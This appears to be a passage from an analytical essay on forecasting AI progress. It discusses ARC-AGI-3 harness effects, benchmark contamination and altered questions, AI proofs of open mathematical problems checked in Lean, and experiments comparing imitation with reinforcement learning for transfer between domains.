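By July, there was some change in scores to extrapolate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary of 9 July, discussed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. The next table extrapolates the rise from 0.43% on 1 May to 7.8% on 9 July in three ways. The S-curve is the same function that METR and the capability index use.

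| Method | 3 September | 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14% | 22% |
| Constant percentage growth | 82% | Over 100% |
| S-curve | 49% | 96% |
| Actual leading score | 62.7% | 81.2% |

All three methods fit the two starting points perfectly, but their forecasts for a date only eight weeks away differ by a factor of almost six. The S-curve does best, though it is too low in September and too high in November. A forecaster would have needed a reason other than fit to choose it in advance.

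### What the models got wrong in May

A model can score near zero on a game and still partly understand it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs. ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, then checked the findings by hand.

Models often identified what a key did without working out how to use it. By its fourth move in the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified a key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key release paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container and then dip it to copy the picture, and it scored 0%.

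The two models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout, and the models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. They guessed how a whole game worked from a resemblance on the screen, then wasted moves testing the guess. This is close to what the coverage argument implies for a system that relies on its training data in an unfamiliar setting. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official runs, so these examples come from separate runs in which the testers elicited it.

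Winning a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and the model never recovered from its mistake. In ar25, it identified almost at once that its moves were mirrored. On the next level it found that it could move the mirror line, but then began to assume rules that did not exist. GPT-5.5 tended instead to fail by naming the right idea among many others and not committing to it.

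Astra behaved differently four months later. In one set of runs, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find a way through, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and built a tool to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had lacked such a check in ka59. The replays in May showed that models could find individual rules quickly, so a careful reader might have expected more progress than the flat line suggested. But the reader could not have told from the replays whether the missing step would take four months or ten years.

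### Practice or adaptation

The foundation's evidence that developers trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles includes a response from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzle files store colours as numbers. The foundation's prompt didn't include the test's name or the colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had clearly learned from ARC material. Since public puzzles had been online for years, this alone doesn't show that Google trained it on many more, or how much the exposure helped.

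Cognizant trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, so a high score on the oldest test requires neither a large model nor wide knowledge. It solved only about 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Much of its skill did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format, though its size may also have limited it.

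A solver does not need a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that looks for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public set, using about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. In both projects, people built their knowledge of the puzzle format into the system. The results show that systems built this way can solve unseen puzzles, but not that GPT-6 Astra or any other general model solves them the same way.

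A model's *harness*, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can use, can also contain much of a solution. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0% without it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that success on games for which someone has designed a harness does not carry over to unseen games.

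The result is good evidence that transfer between games was erratic, but not that there was none. The Decoder calls tr87 a known game, but *ARC-AGI-3* does not list it among the researchers' three targets. Unless the researchers knew the variant from elsewhere, the harness worked almost perfectly on one unfamiliar game, tr87, and not at all on another, bp35. People also found bp35 much harder. Two of 14 solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

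Scores on public games are weak evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They report a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games without the harness. But they reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, and the ARC Prize Foundation has not verified the result. The foundation has also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

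GPT-6 Astra's result is much harder to explain this way, because it came from hidden games and general-purpose software. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Blind trial and error would have taken far more moves. Using so few also left little room for exploration, so Astra may already have had useful expectations about how games like these work.

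The foundation already estimates the fewest moves that each level requires once a player knows the rules. Comparing Astra's moves with that minimum on the first levels, where a newcomer has to experiment, would help to distinguish earlier practice from learning. If Astra hardly experimented even there, earlier practice would be more likely. If it experimented at first and then played almost perfectly, that would look more like learning.

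### One model with two scores

Astra's two scores on the hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's features that preserve reasoning and condense long sessions. Neither harness contains instructions for playing a particular game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
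|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, even the setting with no extra reasoning scored 96.7%, so more reasoning could add little. With the Standard harness, more effort usually helped a lot, though the lowest setting did better than the next one up. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for the gap between the harnesses.

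The best Provider Adapter run did better than the best Standard run and cost less, at $18,817 (about $342 for each of the 55 games) compared with $26,098. Astra used fewer moves than people but cost more, since a human tester cost about $13 per attempt, plus another $5 for a solved game.

Harnesses also affect the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI measured 38.3% when it ran the model with retained reasoning and condensed sessions. OpenAI ran that test itself, but if the figure is roughly right, the standard score was far below what models could do in July. A trend line from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September would therefore combine progress in models with a change of software.

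Chollet's answer was to allow general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and were not made for ARC-AGI-3, and to exclude software built around the test. He accepted that this makes companies harder to compare, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both a Standard score, which is better for comparing models over time, and a Provider Adapter score, which is closer to what a customer could get from a model. The two can differ greatly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%.

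ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, even with a score of 99.9%. When the foundation launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the games share one narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals. They do not test whether a system can work with colleagues who change their minds, or on a project whose aim is unclear even to the client.

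### The 2026 competition

Systems entered in the foundation's yearly competition must run offline, within strict limits on computing power, so entrants cannot use the largest commercial models. Winners must also publish their work. The results of 4 December 2026 therefore show what people can do with small systems when they know the kind of task in advance.

The researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her team's press release, confirms that four teams passed the 85% grand prize threshold, which nobody had reached before. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, about twice the score of Cognizant's single model on ARC-AGI-2.

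Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, ahead of Chen's team with 71.16% and a team from Nvidia with about 59%. In a preview competition in August 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen and then exploring. The foundation tests commercial models on different games from the competition's hidden ones, so Tufa's score can't be ranked against Astra's 62.7%.

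The winning entry for an interim prize in the summer gives some idea of why small systems improved. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entry, by Tufa, which used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model wrote and ran short programs as it played, much as with the Duke harness. Tufa found that handmade tools made it perform worse, and that the gains came from better underlying models and from showing the model the board as an image as well as text. If that is right, general progress in AI helped with the games more than Tufa's knowledge of them did.

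But the competition also supports the coverage argument. Its organisers published the format in March, and by November thousands of teams had worked on it, with 25 public games and the incentive of a large prize. The hidden games still had unfamiliar rules, but the people who built the systems now knew the general kind of task. Few kinds of office work will ever get that much attention. Even with all this effort, nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for the games.

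The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first scores will be the most useful to forecasters, because developers will have had no chance to practise on the published examples. A high first score would therefore be difficult to explain by practice. A low one would be only weak evidence that progress on puzzles and games does not carry over, because the foundation looks for abilities that current models lack.

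## Altered, newly written and unsolved problems

The ARC Prize Foundation can keep its tests unfamiliar because it invents them. In mathematics and programming, many of the best-known tests have been public for years, so a high score may reflect skill, familiarity with the questions or both. Testers try to separate the two by altering known questions, writing new ones and setting problems that nobody has solved.

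### Changing names, numbers and sizes

If a model's score drops when a problem's names and numbers change but the method for solving it doesn't, the model was probably relying partly on the original wording. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They turned questions into templates, filled in new names and numbers, and in some versions added an irrelevant fact. For example, a question might ask how many apples Mara picked if she picked 40 on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, and mention that three of them were rather small. A model that answers 62 has wrongly subtracted the small apples. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant fact cut accuracy by up to 65%.

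Fodor collects similar results from the same period. ChatGPT changed 20% to 40% of its answers when researchers slightly reworded the questions. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. On a test about other people's false beliefs, GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions and nothing right on two of the five.

However, a model may score lower on altered questions simply because they are harder. Bigger numbers make arithmetic harder, and irrelevant details mislead people too. It is therefore fairer to compare the model's drop with the drop in people's scores on the same changes. If a model drops from 95% to 80% and people drop from 95% to 90%, only ten points of the model's fifteen-point drop need another explanation. Once a developer has trained a model on altered questions, a steady score no longer shows that the model understands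 the method.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, varied the size of puzzles instead of their wording. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short rule solves the puzzle for any number of discs, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point, they also began to write less. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably carry out logical steps.

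A model that gets each move right, for example, 99.9% of the time but cannot correct a mistake would also fail suddenly.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's grasp of the rule is the same in every row. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a related objection, that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In preliminary tests, models solved the 15-disc puzzle very reliably when they had to write a program instead of listing 32,767 moves. But that program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it. The Apple researchers replied that their models did no better even when the prompt contained the algorithm. The same was true of Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that needs fewer moves.

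Another of their puzzles, River Crossing, had a worse flaw, because some of the larger versions had no solution. The researchers answered that the models had already failed on smaller ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions, and models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. The River Crossing failure therefore came mostly from the test, while the Tower of Hanoi failure seems to have been partly real.

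All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote programs to plan its moves in the ARC games, can clearly apply rules it has just discovered. The older studies are still a useful guide to what can go wrong in such tests.

### Questions written after training

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new questions that match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Familiarity with the GSM8K questions had raised some scores, but it could not account for most of the progress on school mathematics.

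Other drops were far larger. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of public physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. If the two sets were equally hard and the model had memorised a share *m* of the public answers, then

public score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × fresh score

which gives *m* = 0.39 ÷ 0.74, or about 53%. GPT-4 would have known half the public answers by heart. That estimate is too high if the fresh questions demanded more calculation, at which GPT-4 was weak.

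Programming contests provide new, dated questions every week. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. New contests may be harder than old ones, but a gradual rise in difficulty should lower scores gradually. A sudden fall for problems published after a model's training data ends suggests contamination.

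Practice on a type of task can help a model answer newly written questions of that type, even if it has never seen those questions. Fodor cites research that found GPT-3 models had an advantage of about 20 percentage points on older benchmarks over newer ones, which the researchers attributed to earlier practice on the same kinds of task.

Faulty tests can push scores the other way. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The audit covered the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 82 of these (59.4%), about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests accepted only the official repairs, a model that had never seen them could not score above about 84%. But OpenAI also found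 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that has memorized the official repair can pass even a faulty test. Gains above 84% may therefore come from memorization instead of improved programming ability.

These errors also affect trends. Faulty tests flatten the top of a score curve and can make progress seem to stall. Contamination tends to steepen the curve, because each new model's training data is more likely to include the answers. A forecaster who sees only the scores can't tell how large either effect is.

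### FrontierMath and its hidden problems

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and kept almost all of them private. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, though not the same six. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

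Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from corrections to the problems. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Scores then rose for all models while their ranking stayed roughly the same, so the errors had probably caused correct answers to be marked wrong. But corrections alone could not have raised a score from 5% to 97.6%.

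Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI held back the other 20. The June revision cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, so at least 13 of those 20 remain. Astra failed about one problem in the tier at most. If Epoch AI continued to keep the remaining held-back problems to itself, Astra solved nearly all of them without OpenAI having seen the answers.

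This is strong evidence of skill at hard problems that a model has not met before. But whoever wrote each problem already knew the answer. To find out whether AI can go further, testers need problems without known answers.

### Problems nobody has solved

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, had marked them "open" because he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. That was useful, but a test of unsolved problems is supposed to exclude solutions that have already been published.

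Companies also tend to announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a model attempted or what the attempts cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures on his site that were still open in August 2026. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

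There was no solution sheet to mark the answers against, so the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic axioms. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture they meant, but after that the proof either passes or fails.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software, which raised its total to five. Those extra attempts don't count toward the benchmark score. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

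| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, attempted two to five times each | None | 0 of 172 | None |

Problem 1 is to find how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them add up to the same total. For four numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős, who considered this perhaps his first serious problem, conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

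Success seems to have depended much more on the choice of problem than on luck. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. The average success rate of 3% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of solving any particular open problem. The average is also imprecise, because two successes in 68 conjectures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

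Astra scored 3% on these problems and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the same month. Novelty does not explain the whole difference, since Bloom picked problems that had defeated experts, and writing proofs in Lean adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof about distances between points, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finished translating it.

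The score soon looked low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, though all 68 had been open two months earlier. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it can't be the next point on Astra's trend line.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. The claimed full solutions cover about 234 problems, or about 6% of those the model attempted. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results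 it considered significant, or lower, because some of the claims may be wrong.

Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error in one that the other two depended on, and revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in advanced mathematics.

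One of the results that has received the most expert attention concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would explain a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. It says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a strip one unit wide. Mathematicians had only been able to rule out zeros in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. There is a Lean proof, and other people have rerun the check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists, including two whose techniques the proof used, worked through the argument themselves. One of them called the implications "staggering". However, this result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much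 more computing than the average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Many of the other manuscripts are hard even to read. A mathematician recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

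A Lean proof doesn't always confirm the written argument published with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, after checking that the Lean version stated the right problem. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof.

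On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge worked with Claude over several months, so the proof is weaker evidence than the Erdős results of what a model can do alone.

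### How new the solutions are

An unsolved problem has no published answer to memorise, but solving it may require only a new combination of known methods. The number theorists who studied the result about the strip had expected any such proof to require new concepts, but found that it combined old ones in a surprising way. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. No one can yet say what ideas Alpöge's proof contains, because it is too long and rough.

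People were close to some of these results too. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s.

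The results are still impressive, since most human research also combines existing ideas, and combining them across hundreds of pages is difficult. But forecasters need to know whether AI has begun to produce ideas with no close precedent, because a model that recombines known methods will go furthest in fields with a large written literature. One possible test, from Witten, is the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, known as the mass gap. It has no comparable earlier work to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it within a year or two, recombination would be a much less convincing explanation.

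### What the proof checker contributes

Mathematics has an advantage over most other work because a model can make many attempts and Lean, a proof checker, rejects every failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A perfect checker would identify the correct attempt for the user, who would otherwise have 50 plausible answers and no way to choose among them.

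Most fields have checks that fall between the two. The table assumes the same 5% success rate and a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the check accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
| All of them | 5% |

A model equally skilled at both kinds of task would look like a brilliant mathematician in the top row and a poor adviser in the bottom one. Software is probably near the top, although the audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that automatic tests can be wrong in ways that a Lean proof can't. A plan to reorganise a hospital is much nearer the bottom, because the hospital's managers may not know for years whether the plan was good, and even then they won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

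Checks help during training as well, so the speed of progress in mathematics is what the coverage argument would predict.

In First Proof, a contest for AI systems, experts rather than a program judged the answers. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, and the systems answered in ordinary mathematical prose. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten, with limited human supervision. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five were likely correct, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident about. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a second round, in which thirty referees marked 39 submissions from four systems, and seven of ten problems received at least one passing grade.

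Models can write sound research proofs without a program to approve them, at least when the proofs are short. This is evidence that the skill doesn't depend entirely on filtering out failures. But OpenAI's own confidence was not a reliable guide to which submissions were good, and the organisers needed a panel of thirty experts to judge them, which a hospital manager asking a model for a reorganisation plan doesn't have.

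Mathematics also differs from most work in that someone else has usually stated the problem exactly. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures how well a model solves problems, not whether it can find ones worth solving. In much of research, choosing the question is the harder part. In business, too, a client might ask for a faster way to process complaints when the useful discovery is that most of them come from one badly worded letter.

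Even with these differences, the results are evidence that current systems can do more than repeat what they have seen. They also make it less plausible that unfamiliarity alone limits AI in other fields. Success in mathematics is a good reason to expect rapid progress on new problems in well-documented fields where a program can check the results, such as parts of chip design. It is a much weaker reason where the work is hard to check, and forecasters need to know whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on those that are hard to check.

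## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Much of the measured trend in AI progress comes from tests of mathematics and programming, and developers train models heavily on both. If that training also makes models better at other work, the trend is evidence about that work too. Researchers investigate this by training a model in one domain and testing it in others.

If gains in mathematics transferred completely to unfamiliar tasks, any gap in performance between the two would stay constant. With only partial transfer, the gap grows every year, and the forecast's error grows with it. Training in one domain may also make a model worse at things it could do before, which is called negative transfer.

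### How the experiments work

Researchers start from a *base model*, which has usually had little training beyond pretraining. They train a copy of it on, for example, mathematics problems, then test both the copy and the original on programming, planning and conversation. The two differ only in the extra training, so any difference in their scores must come from that training or from chance. Commercial models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them can't show which of these caused an improvement.

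Most of these experiments compare two ways of training. In imitation (supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often ones that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a reward for each correct result makes similar attempts more likely. For example, a worked solution for 17 × 24 might add 340 and 68 to get 408, and a model trained by imitation learns those steps. A model trained by reinforcement learning might write 16 attempts, some of which subtract 17 from 425 instead, and every attempt that ends in 408 earns the same reward.

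### Changed rules and changed pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model answered with compass points in training and with words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Other tests kept the rules but changed the pictures.

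| What changed in the test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
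| Cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

After imitation training, the model chose the right direction word in only 1.3% of steps, much less often than it would have by guessing. It probably kept answering with compass points. Reinforcement learning raised every score, but with the new card values the model still failed about 85% of the time. The instructions stated the new rule, so the model only had to follow it, whereas a player of the ARC games has to discover the rules.

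Reinforcement learning in this experiment depended on earlier imitation training. The "before" model had already had some, and without it every attempt at reinforcement learning on the card game failed, because the model's long, rambling answers gave the checker nothing to reward. After too much imitation training, however, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules. Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could revise its answer up to ten times using the checker's feedback. Its score under the new card values then rose by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points when it had a single try and the same computing budget.

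### From mathematics to other subjects

The card and navigation tests each stay within one task. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines transfer between subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred more of their improvement in mathematics to other tasks. Because those models differed in many ways, they then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions and another by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

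| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The averages overstate how broadly the gains transferred. About two thirds of the gain in the second row after reinforcement learning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation raised it to 68.6%, so the base model may have had more trouble giving answers in the required form than planning. On the other three tests in that row, reinforcement learning added an average of about 10 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

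Huan and colleagues also calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative gain in other subjects by the average in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is 80% for the second row and 29% for the third. Relative gains are very large when the starting score is low, so a rise from 10% to 28.2% on one conversation test counts as a gain of 182%. Without that test and the planning test, the two index values would fall to about 15% and 5%.

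Training may partly transfer a way of working from one domain to another. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to use code while solving mathematics problems. It then also did better on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy.

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has the advantage because it reinforces answers the model already tends to write, and so changes the rest of the model less. Their measurements of the models' internal activity mostly support this. On the conversation group, however, the activity shifted almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after imitation (38.2), even though the average score rose after reinforcement learning and fell by more than half after imitation. The size of the shift therefore can't fully explain the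 difference.

A later experiment shows that transfer depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on Huan's mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. The Gemma version had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the Qwen version, so Qwen may have had easier gains left to make.

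Cheng and colleagues attribute the results to a change in which strategies a model chooses. The model improves on a new task if a strategy that earned rewards in mathematics also works there, and gets worse if the task needs a strategy that training has made rarer. To predict whether training will help or hurt, a forecaster would have to know which strategies the task needs, which is hard for an unfamiliar task.

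Reinforcement learning does not always generalize better than imitation. *LUMOS* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for reinforcement learning on two sets of programming problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model sometimes works as well or better. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed performance in other domains less than imitation did, but its gains there were limited.

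### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes by giving models many attempts at each problem.

If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the model does far better on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 256 barely changes, so training has made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model fails in all 256 attempts and the trained model succeeds, training has probably added a new ability.

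The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual problems with models of up to 14 billion. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others.

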